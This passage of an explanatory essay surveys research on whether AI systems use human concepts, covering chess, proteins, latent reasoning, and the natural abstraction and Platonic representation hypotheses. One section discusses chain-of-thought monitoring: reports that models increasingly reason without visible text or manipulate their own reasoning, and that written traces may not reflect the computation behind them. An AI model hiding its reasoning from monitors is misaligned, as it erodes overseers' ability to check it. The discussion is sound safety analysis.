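Together the players went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. The article probably contains a misprint, because the improvement it gives for the fourth player, 6 percentage points, fits 7 of 16 better than the printed 7 of 15.

The grandmasters each studied different concepts, 13 in total. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about once in 18 tries, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because any set of whole-number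 changes across the 13 concepts that fits their other figures has a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with the larger value, the average gain is more than twice its standard error.

The cause of the gain is less clear. The researchers also trained the artificial student on random positions for comparison, but they describe no human control group, such as grandmasters who studied good but unrelated AlphaZero moves between the two tests. Without one, we can't rule out that the players mainly learned to expect surprising answers and so looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level look for strange moves anyway. They also mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty. They divided the puzzles randomly between the two tests, but with only four per concept, one test could easily have been harder by chance. They present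 the study as a proof of concept, which is fair.

One puzzle illustrates such an idea. White has a bishop to develop, and the grandmaster put it on the square e3, a natural choice. AlphaZero puts it on g5 first. In the main continuation, Black advances a pawn to h6 to chase the bishop away, and it retreats to e3. The detour takes White an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White then has the better position, but would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

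Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues think the novelty lies in how the concept combines familiar elements. The grandmaster called the idea in another puzzle for the same concept useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that people have firm expectations about which ideas apply in which positions, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. On this account, AlphaZero's knowledge differs from ours largely in when it applies familiar ideas.

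The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, so at least part of it seems learnable from examples. Nobody has put the concept fully into words. Schut and colleagues admit that the common element in the concept's puzzles is not obvious, and describe it only roughly as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses and improving the placement of one's own pieces. The player is much like the birdwatcher in the second section, but sorts less reliably.

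The study could not have found a concept that people are unable to learn, because the first filter kept only what another player, though an artificial one, could learn from examples. Schut and colleagues use the letters *M* and *H* for what machines and people know, much as Pierucci and colleagues do, but the gap they explored consists of what people do not know yet. If AlphaZero also has distinctions for which people lack an adequate concept, they may be among the discarded 97.6%. Many familiar ideas and vectors that fit only one position may be there too, and the filter does not separate the three kinds.

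### Do human concepts fade in the later layers?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim about a different program, that its later layers "drift toward alien representations". The program is a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. They used three kinds of probe to test whether its activations distinguished positions with and without each of six human concepts, such as control of the centre or a knight outpost (a well-placed, secure knight). The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but typically only 50–65% accurate by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would be about 50% accurate.

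The fall in accuracy is clear, but the conclusion goes well beyond it. The last layers have to produce a move, and the network may not need to keep the information that White controls the centre once it has used it. The information could also remain in a form the probes missed, as it did when researchers labelled Othello discs "black" and "white". Even if the human concepts do disappear, the experiment doesn't identify anything that replaces them. To show that the network uses other distinctions, researchers would have to find those distinctions and test whether changing them changes the moves.

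There are also reasons to doubt the probes. The most flexible of the three, which uses all the activations in a layer, did worst in almost every case. For pawn play in the centre it scored 66.8%, compared with 85.7% for the simple concept vectors. It had to learn from 80,896 activations per position, but the collection of standard positions contained only 1,500 examples across all its themes, so it could easily have memorised irrelevant details.

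Lomasov and colleagues also tested positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on these positions, falling from 83.6% to 72.4% on knight outposts, for instance. The researchers take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. They may be right, since the network also plays Chess960 much worse. But 72.4% is still far above guessing, and some of the drop may have occurred because the probes had learned details specific to standard positions.

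Experts supplied all six concepts, so people could learn them. Studies like this one can measure how much of a human vocabulary a network uses at each stage, but not whether people could learn any other concepts it uses.

### New variables for a pendulum

Physicists describe a swinging pendulum by its angle and its angular speed. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021) describes a system that found its own variables from videos of moving objects, including single and double pendulums, without a list of physical quantities to choose from. The variables it found do not look like angles or speeds.

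The familiar quantities can still be recovered from these variables. For the single pendulum, a further model could estimate the angle from the system's two variables with an average error of 6 degrees. Estimates from two numbers that a standard statistical method extracted from a larger internal layer had an error of 20 or 63 degrees, depending on the layer. The researchers found that the variables for other systems also corresponded to known physical quantities, and noticed symmetries in the new variables.

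We should expect machines to use variables that people do not, because more than one set of variables can describe the same motion. If *θ* is a pendulum's angle and *ω* its speed, both in suitable units, then *a* = *θ* + *ω* and *b* = *θ* − *ω* contain the same information. For *θ* = 0.3 and *ω* = 0.5, we get *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.2, and can recover the angle as half of *a* + *b*. A double pendulum has two angles and two speeds, which allows more such combinations, and a network can also use nonlinear combinations that are much harder to recognise.

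Training partly determines how strange the variables look. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a later system trained to find variables that change smoothly over time. For the same kinds of motion, including the double pendulum, its variables followed orderly paths, while variables found without this requirement were highly disorganised. So the pendulum studies are mostly another example of familiar content in an unfamiliar form. People can use the new variables with a formula or a computer, but may never find them intuitive.

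### Unlabelled is not the same as unintelligible

Biology seems a more promising place to look for new content, since nobody has a complete set of concepts for how proteins work. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns from millions of these chains much as a chatbot learns from text. *InterPLM* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract thousands of interpretable features from such a model and compared them with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts record the known parts and functions of proteins. It then repeated the process on a model with random weights. That model's features matched individual amino acids but none of the more complex biological concepts tested, so the trained model's features for those concepts came from training.

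Some features were active on proteins for which the database had no matching entry. This can happen simply because the database is incomplete. Suppose a feature is active on 100 proteins, and the database lists a zinc-binding site in 92 of them. The other eight may well have the same site, but nobody has recorded it yet. *InterPLM* reports that features could identify missing entries in this way. The model would then have found new facts about a category that biologists already use.

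A feature that matches no category in the database is more interesting, but databases record only certain kinds of property. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) looks at the shape the protein chain folds into. Asking a chatbot to describe the proteins that most strongly activate a feature works less well for this, because the description depends on what scientists have already written about those proteins and may neglect their structure. Biologists can easily understand a feature that tracks a particular bend in the chain, even if no database records that bend.

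Some features may remain unexplained after researchers have checked both the databases and the geometry. They could be artefacts of the autoencoder, or they could track a real property of proteins that nobody has thought of. Laboratory experiments can help to distinguish these possibilities, for example by showing that proteins with the feature share some behaviour that other proteins lack. But a successful experiment also gives biologists the beginnings of a concept, because scientists usually acquire new categories by learning what a feature predicts and how to recognise it. A feature is therefore often unannotated only until more research is done. None of these protein studies has found a feature that people remained unable to understand after a serious attempt to teach it to them.

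## Does a system need human language to reason with what it knows?

A model could share all of our concepts and still combine them without words. People seem to do this sometimes. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) cites brain-imaging studies in which the regions that handle language stayed largely inactive during various reasoning tasks. But language models usually do better on hard problems if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. The reasoning may happen in this text, or the text may be a by-product of reasoning that happens elsewhere.

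### What writing a step does

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs the text so far through all its layers. The activations of the final layer at the latest position are called the last hidden state. The model uses this state to score every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and chooses one token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

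Suppose the last hidden state is (2.0, 1.8), where the first number is the score for "left" and the second is the score for "right". The standard formula gives probabilities of 55% and 45%. If the model chooses "left", the next pass begins with the list of numbers that represents "left", which is the same whether the choice was close or certain. Later positions can still draw on earlier activations through attention, but only the chosen word goes through all the layers again.

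Writing out intermediate results helps because a network's fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it produces a token. To work out (7 × 8 − 9) × 6, a model can write 56, then 47, then 282, so that each pass can use the previous result.

### Feeding back the hidden state

Hao and colleagues removed the choice of word. In their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), the model uses its last hidden state directly as the next input:

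- Ordinary step: hidden state → probabilities → one token → that token's list of numbers → next pass
- Coconut step: hidden state → next pass

In the example above, the next pass would begin with (2.0, 1.8) and so would keep the information that the choice was close. After a set number of these steps, the model switches back to words and gives its answer. Hao and colleagues call each fed-back state a continuous thought.

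The model learned in stages, starting with solutions written out in words. Continuous thoughts then replaced the first written step, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. Training rewarded the model for predicting the remaining text, but did not require a continuous thought to encode the sentence it had replaced.

The model was GPT-2, a small one from 2019. The tests included GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. To solve a ProsQA puzzle, the model has to find a chain of statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus" that leads to the right conclusion.

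| Training | Steps before the answer | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions | Written | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | None | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Answers only | Blank tokens | 16.4% | 75.9% |
| In stages (Coconut) | Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| In stages | Blank tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| In stages | None | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Final stage only | Continuous thoughts | 14.4% | 76.1% |

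Staged training explains most of the improvement on ProsQA, since a model that learned in stages but had only blank tokens did almost as well as the one with continuous thoughts. The result is therefore weaker evidence for reasoning without words than it appears. On GSM8k, the content of the continuous thoughts did matter, because accuracy was ten percentage points higher with them than with blank tokens. Continuous thoughts were still less accurate than written steps, but they used about a third as many tokens.

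Hao and colleagues also suggest that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, so that the model searches them in parallel. In one puzzle, when they made the model return to words after one continuous thought, it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus" as the next category. After two, it gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which it could reach only through a different first step, so the first thought had evidently not limited the model to "lempus".

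This is weaker evidence of a search than it may appear, because any language model spreads its probability over several words when it is unsure of the next one. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes the parallel search as a hypothesis. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess, argues against the common view that a model uses continuous thoughts as a scratchpad, and attributes more of its performance to its trained weights. The model with no intermediate steps scored high on ProsQA, which fits that explanation.

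*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, also reports theoretical results on what such states could do. One shows that a model can keep several lines of reasoning in the same continuous state. Another shows that high certainty helps a model carry out exact steps but makes it explore less. These results establish what is possible, but researchers still have to find out whether a particular trained model works this way.

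A model that reasons without words may still use familiar concepts. When Hao and colleagues translated the first continuous thought in a mathematics problem into tokens, they often found numbers that would occur in an ordinary calculation. Human language was also important in training, since a model trained without gradually replacing written steps with continuous thoughts did no better than one trained only on answers.

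### Repeating the same layers

A model can also do more work before each token by using some of its layers repeatedly. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a language model of this kind, called a recurrent-depth model. It has three parts. The prelude *P* turns the text *x* into activations *e*, the recurrent block *R* updates an internal state *s* again and again, and the coda *C* turns the final state into probabilities for the next token:

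*e* = *P*(*x*)

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1 to *r*

probabilities = *C*(*s*ᵣ)

The state *s*₀ is random, and the model receives *e* again in every round. An old method for finding square roots shows why this can work. To find the square root of 2, start with any positive guess *s* and repeatedly replace it with the average of *s* and 2/*s*. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Starting from 3 takes a little longer to reach the same answer. Every round applies the same rule and needs the original number, 2.

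The model has two layers in the prelude, four in the block and two in the coda. With 32 repetitions of the block, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores the weights for only eight. It has 3.5 billion weights. Geiping and colleagues trained it on about 800 billion tokens of ordinary text, code and mathematics, varying the number of repetitions at random.

With 32 repetitions of the block, the model solved 34.8% of GSM8k problems under strict marking and 42.1% under more lenient marking. With one repetition it solved none, but this exaggerates the benefit of repetition because training had prepared the model for about 32 repetitions on average. A fairer comparison is with a second model of the same design that used the block only once, even in training. After 180 billion tokens of training, the repeating model scored 9.0% and the other 1.8%, although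 the repeating model used far more computation per token.

Repeating a block doesn't guarantee that a model will use the extra rounds. In an earlier training run, the network learned to ignore the incoming state, and 32 repetitions were no better than one. In the successful model, some activations moved in orbits as the block repeated on prompts involving numbers. These orbits resemble the circular representations of numbers in other networks.

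The model achieved its best GSM8k scores with a prompt that included eight examples with written steps, so it could write out its reasoning as well as repeat its layers before each token. These scores therefore do not show that repeating layers can replace written reasoning. Geiping and colleagues consider the two compatible, and describe their model as a proof of concept.

Research from 2026 has not shown that reasoning in internal states (latent reasoning) matches written reasoning in large models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that most work on latent reasoning emphasises accuracy and efficiency. It instead examines how the internal steps affect one another and relate to written reasoning. The title of *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) implies that a gap remained.

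The computation and memory required may also limit the method. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each repetition requires another full pass through the block, and that in standard software the memory needed grows with the number of repetitions. Geiping and colleagues could avoid much of this memory growth by letting later repetitions overwrite what earlier ones had stored, and this did not lower the model's score on a conversation test.

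### Correct answers after irrelevant steps

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the steps a model writes out lead to its answer in the way they appear to. They used mazes, where a program can check every step. Their models had about 380 million weights and learned from 500,000 mazes, each on a 30-by-30 grid.

The written steps, or trace, came from A\*, a standard search method. A\* scores each square it reaches by adding the number of steps from the start and the estimated number of steps remaining, and it explores the square with the lowest score first. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal is at (2, 5). The square (1, 4) is one step from the start and at least two from the goal, so the trace contains the line "create 1 4 c1 c2". When A\* explores that square, it adds a line to the trace beginning with "close".

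One group of models learned from correct traces followed by correct paths. A second group also learned from correct paths, but each path followed a trace from a different maze. These models learned to write a well-formed but irrelevant search before answering. A third group learned from paths alone.

| Training examples | Trained and tested on mazes without loops | Trained and tested on mazes with random walls | Trained on random walls, tested on cave-like mazes |
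|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Correct traces and paths | 79.9% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Swapped traces and correct paths | 83.3% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were solving, yet their paths were usually correct. Having a trace greatly improved accuracy on mazes without loops, but the trace did not have to describe a search of the right maze.

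Further training that rewarded correct paths did not reliably make the traces more accurate. In the model trained on correct traces for mazes with random walls, it raised the share of correct paths on such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A single illegal step made a trace invalid, so some of the invalid traces may have been nearly right.

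The length of a trace was also a poor guide to difficulty. In a related experiment, a model solved only five of 100 mazes that had practically no obstacles, and it often kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit. A long chain of thought may look like careful work on a hard problem when the problem is just unlike the training examples.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that intermediate tokens need not have the meaning people read into them, though they accept that such tokens sometimes can. The experiment supports this limited conclusion well. It doesn't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them, because the models trained on swapped traces had no useful traces to rely on. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that swapping a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, while swapping more eventually raised it again. They think consistency matters more than meaning.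 But accuracy would also fall at first if the model had been using the correct traces and could no longer rely on them.

### When the content of a step matters

The GSM8k results are evidence that models use what they write. Written steps raised GPT-2's accuracy from 16.5% to 42.9%. Adding blank tokens to answer-only training made no difference, and even with staged training, blank tokens reached only 24.1%. If written steps helped only by giving the model extra time, blank tokens should have helped more. The comparison is imperfect because the written solutions, at about 25 tokens, gave the model more passes than the blanks did.

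Hao and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues that suggests why tasks differ. Filler tokens such as dots work well on problems that a model can split into parts and solve in parallel, but they don't extend what it can compute the way a chain of thought does. In (7 × 8 − 9) × 6, each step after the first needs the previous result, which a written "56" carries into the next pass but a dot does not.

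A trace can therefore affect the answer even if it doesn't mean the same thing to the model as it does to us. With the swapped traces, the tokens helped but their apparent meaning was irrelevant. In a written calculation, though, the model probably uses the same number that a person reads. We could test this directly by changing the 56 to 57 and checking whether the final answer changes to 288.

### Reading the reasoning of frontier models

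Developers have a practical reason to care whether a system reasons in human language. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes reading the chain of thought as the company's main bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. OpenAI tries to reward the results of reasoning without supervising the reasoning text, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide unwanted aims in that text.

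Pachocki reports that, according to OpenAI's evaluations, OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing". He gives three reasons. Reasoning is now mixed with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and they have become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

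The third reason is the most relevant to whether a system needs language to reason. It is a developer's statement about its own models, based on evidence that outsiders can't check, and the essay gives no figures. It is plausible, though, because every transformer does some computation in its layers before it produces each token. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, could add 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. A more capable network may be able to solve harder problems this way.

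OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, has made the issue more prominent. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a technique that improved the model will also make less of its "thinking" visible. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that some experts worry that Astra, which reportedly uses recurrent depth, is a dangerous step towards models with opaque reasoning. The article also reports Pachocki's statement that OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' chain of thought interpretable. An online essay, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, guesses that Astra repeats its layers three or four times, far fewer than the 32 repetitions in Geiping and colleagues' experiment.

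The technical writer Sebastian Raschka argues that repeating layers does not by itself suppress a visible chain of thought. Repeating layers may reduce the number of written steps a model needs, but so may making the model larger. If he is right, avoiding repeated layers would not be enough to keep a model's reasoning in words.

Pachocki considers the problems "not necessarily insurmountable" and hopes to combine reading the chain of thought with monitors that read a network's activations directly. Valmeekam and colleagues think it is unwise to rely on reasoning text in safety-critical work without better evidence that it matches the model's internal computation, and would rather have a third party verify the model's solutions and decisions. Their maze results justify caution, but they don't show that reading the text is useless. A monitor can work if the text reliably predicts what a model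 will do, even if it leaves out much of the computation. Developers would have to establish that reliability for each new model.

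## Why might machines arrive at human concepts anyway?

A model is much easier to monitor through its text or its activations if it uses concepts that people share. The simplest reason to expect language models to use such concepts is that they learn from people. People wrote nearly all of the training text, using concepts such as bird, debt and promise. A model predicting the next word of a story about a broken promise will do better if it tracks who promised what. Developers then train the model further on people's judgements of its answers, which favours answers that make sense to those people. Developers also often want a human-like system. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) concede in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this preference could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

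All this explains how a model learns human concepts, but it doesn't rule out the model learning others too. Predicting text could also reward distinctions that no writer had in mind, such as differences in punctuation that reveal which website a paragraph came from.

Human text can't be the whole explanation. AlphaZero's network contained many human chess concepts although it was never trained on human games, and Othello-GPT tracked the board from lists of moves alone. Perhaps the subject itself leads any good learner towards certain concepts.

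### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds in the same environment will settle on roughly the same concepts. If this is true, most human concepts have a faithful and reasonably short translation into the concepts that a capable AI system uses.

Concepts seem to converge in practice, as Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents*, even though two models can make exactly the same predictions with quite different internal structures, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Babies, for instance, learn a new word from a handful of examples. In a room with only 20 objects, a word could apply to any of about a million (2²⁰) groups of them, and three yes-or-no examples would still leave 131,072. A child who gets the word right after three examples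 must already have favoured a few of those groups, and the adults who use the word must have favoured the same ones.

But children and adults have similar brains, so this is better evidence about people than about machines. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to find conditions under which a concept would carry over between any two minds.

### Two batches of coin flips

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two sets of observations, and let Λ be a latent. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

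- **Mediation.** Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about *X*₂ from *X*₁. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose somebody flips a bent coin 1,000 times, gets 700 heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. An observer who knew nothing else about the coin should expect about 700 heads in the second batch, so the first batch is informative about the second. But an observer who already knew that the coin lands heads 70% of the time would learn nothing about the second batch from the first, so the coin's bias mediates between the batches. The bias is also approximately redundant, because either batch alone gives an estimate of it, usually within three percentage points.

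The bias is only approximately redundant because the two estimates will rarely match exactly. Rounding it to the nearest 10% would make them agree more often, but the rounded figure would no longer explain everything the batches share. For example, coins with biases of 66% and 74% would both round to 70%, and the first batch would still help to tell them apart. Most interesting natural latents are approximate in this way, and Wentworth and Lorell prove that their results still hold when there are small errors.

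They calculate the error for a cruder quantity, whether heads or tails came up more often. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen one batch is on average 0.058 bits uncertain about which side won in the other, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. The winning side is almost redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because "mostly heads" fits a bias of 51% as well as one of 99%. Their first theorem states that any latent that mediates must determine any latent that is redundant, so the bias must determine the winning side to within about 0.12 bits.

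### What the theorem guarantees, and for whom

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, divide the flips into the same two batches and assign the same probabilities to every possible outcome. Each uses a latent that mediates between the batches. If Alice's latent is also redundant, it can be calculated from Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses.

This is because Bob's latent must capture everything the batches have in common, which includes Alice's latent. Only natural latents carry this guarantee. For example, Bob might use the complete list of flips in the first batch as his latent. This trivially mediates, because someone who has the list already knows everything in the first batch. For the guarantee to cover this case, it must be possible to work out Alice's latent from the first batch alone. By the same argument, it must also be possible to work it out from the second batch alone.

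But this Bob may have no concept of bias. He has a list of 1,000 results, from which somebody else could estimate the bias by counting heads. The theorem guarantees that the information is there, but not that Bob represents the bias separately or uses it. It also places no limit on how long the calculation might take. A researcher looking for a human concept inside a network could likewise have a proof that the concept is recoverable but no practical way to recover it.

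The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is also a strong one. People are most interested in a machine's concepts when it predicts something better than they can. If a protein model is right about cases that baffle biologists, its predictions differ from theirs, and the theorem doesn't apply to whatever concepts give the model its advantage. It may still apply to the many cases where both predict equally well.

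Natural latents don't always exist, but temperature is an example of one that does. Any small chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the detailed state of a distant one.

When natural latents exist, Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons why many systems would use them. A natural latent is the smallest variable that captures everything the parts share, so a system with limited capacity has reason to keep it instead of the full list. It is also the largest variable that each part reveals by itself, which is useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. These reasons are plausible, but Wentworth and Lorell offer them as intuitions. The natural abstraction hypothesis depends on them being true of trained networks, which has to be tested by experiment.

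### Yudkowsky's view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, expects the opposite. In a 2022 list of AI dangers, he called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and thought that very little inside GPT-3 would translate into human thinking. Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* identifies this difference in expectations as the main source of their disagreements. Wentworth accepts that if natural abstraction fails badly, a system could not reliably represent what human instructions mean, and interpretability would yield only rough correlations that break down in new situations. He thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky's view is right.

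In a more qualified reply to the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI system, because the concept is useful for predicting the natural world. He expects larger differences in concepts related to action, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own internals, such as "easy to understand". How easy something is to understand depends on the mind doing the work, and a machine with nothing like effort might divide problems up quite differently. He also counts human values and corrigibility (the disposition to accept correction) among the concepts that depend on the thinker's internals.

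This version fits the mathematics fairly well. Temperature is a natural concept because every chunk of gas carries information about it, but gases and rocks carry no information about what people find easy. Language models, however, learn from an environment full of people. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that a system which has to predict human behaviour will probably need variables for human values, since people act on their values and constantly talk about them. This seems right for systems trained on human text. Another reader observed that a system whose concepts had nothing in common with ours could not learn science from our books, so it would have to start from scratch.

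The 2022 wording also looks too strong for present language models, because researchers have found directions in them for refusal and many other recognisable concepts. But a model can represent human values to predict people without pursuing those values itself. Yudkowsky mentions this as a separate worry and suspects that it accounts for more of his disagreement with Wentworth.

### Do different networks agree with one another?

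If the world favours certain concepts, networks trained in different ways should come to resemble each other. Huh and colleagues argue that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Pictures and captions are like two sets of shadows cast by the same events, and a network that learned from either could recover the same structure behind them.

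Researchers can compare two networks by looking at which items each one places close together. Comparing activations number by number would be useless, because the networks can differ in size and in what each unit does. Researchers might give 1,024 pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each picture-caption pair, they list the ten nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear on both lists. If the lists for a spaniel share four entries, that pair scores 0.4. The overall score is the average over all pairs.

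Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks agreed more with each other. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, and more detailed captions increased the agreement. But the highest score between language and vision was only 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two neighbours in a list of ten matched. Random lists would score about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a genuine difference.

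*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are better able to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. The third cause is doubtful as a general rule, because gradient descent produced a needlessly complicated network for the picture of a skull. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simplified type of network in which convergence can be perfect, even though most of the equally good solutions do not match each other. Good performance alone therefore does not explain convergence in these networks, and something in training has to select the matching solutions.

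Huh and colleagues also have a mathematical argument, for an idealised world. Some common training methods push a network to make the similarity of two items *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Suppose lemons appear in 1% of scenes, something yellow in 2%, and both in 0.1%. Chance would give 0.02%, so they occur together five times as often as expected, and the PMI is the natural log of 5, or about 1.6. If pictures and sentences record the same events, a network trained on either will learn the same value and the same similarities.

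The argument requires every event to correspond to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, with no information lost in either. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues admit that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also expect less convergence among systems built for a single narrow purpose.

### Correcting for the size of the networks

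Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two problems that each make larger networks look more alike.

One problem is that several popular measures can overstate the similarity of wide networks. These measures compare the whole arrangement of items, including how far apart distant items are. If a network has thousands of activations per layer and the test has only about a thousand items, they give a positive score even to random numbers, and the score rises with the number of activations. Counting shared neighbours is much less vulnerable, because the expected score for unrelated networks depends only on the length of the neighbour lists and the number of items.

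The other problem is that deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. That means 576 comparisons for two 24-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They pair the pictures with the wrong captions, repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, and do this many times. They then find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score *s* so that τ becomes zero:

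calibrated score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ.

A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, for example.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Agreement on overall arrangement, by a standard measure, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For agreement measured by neighbour counts, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore agree more about which items are neighbours, but there is little evidence that their overall arrangements are converging. Even among close neighbours, the models don't agree about the distances. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim, that models converge on which items are neighbours, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

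The correction is convincing, since a score that random numbers can achieve shouldn't count as agreement. But 0.45 is still above zero, and Gröger and colleagues present their results as evidence for or against convergence, not as proof. The scores also depend on the test items. Almost any two competent networks would look similar on a test set of dogs and lorries. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation combines a model with the data it processes, so the model alone is unlikely to explain the agreement.

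Philosophers have objected to the "Platonic" part. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks resemble each other, but argues that their representations could not converge to the probabilities of events in the world, because those probabilities are not themselves a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly denies that convergence justifies conclusions about a single underlying reality. Networks might also agree because their developers use much the same data and training methods.

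### Agreement with people

Even perfect agreement among machines would not show that they use human concepts. As Pierucci and colleagues point out, two independently trained systems could converge on a distinction that people cannot adequately describe. Image classifiers are a mild example, since different networks learn the same faint patterns that people can't see. Someone could consistently believe that all powerful AI systems will end up with the same ontology and that it will be nothing like ours.

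Researchers therefore have to compare machines with people directly, and colour is a good subject for doing so. Huh and colleagues reproduced earlier work showing that language models arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours, with similar shades close together. They obtained roughly the same arrangement by counting which colours occur near each other in photographs. The language models could have learned their arrangement from human descriptions, but the photographs contain none. This is some of the better evidence that the world itself can lead a learner to a human arrangement, although people chose what to photograph.

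Huh and colleagues also cite studies in which networks' measures of visual similarity were much like people's judgments, even when the networks' training had no obvious connection with human perception. Other studies they cite found similarities between networks and brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives predictions from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains share the representation that networks are approaching, then larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models trained on both pictures and text should match brain recordings better. If these predictions failed, that would count against extending the hypothesis to people.

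A single similarity score can hide important differences. Suppose people see a red apple, a red ball and a banana and have to choose the odd one out. Someone who chooses the ball is grouping by kind, and someone who chooses the banana is probably grouping by colour. A network might group differently from people and still agree with them on most such questions, because the two groupings usually give the same answer. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) is about what an overall match consists of. The level of detail also matters, which is a theme of *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). A network could agree with people that two spaniels look alike, but not that a spaniel has more in common with a goldfish than with a rug.

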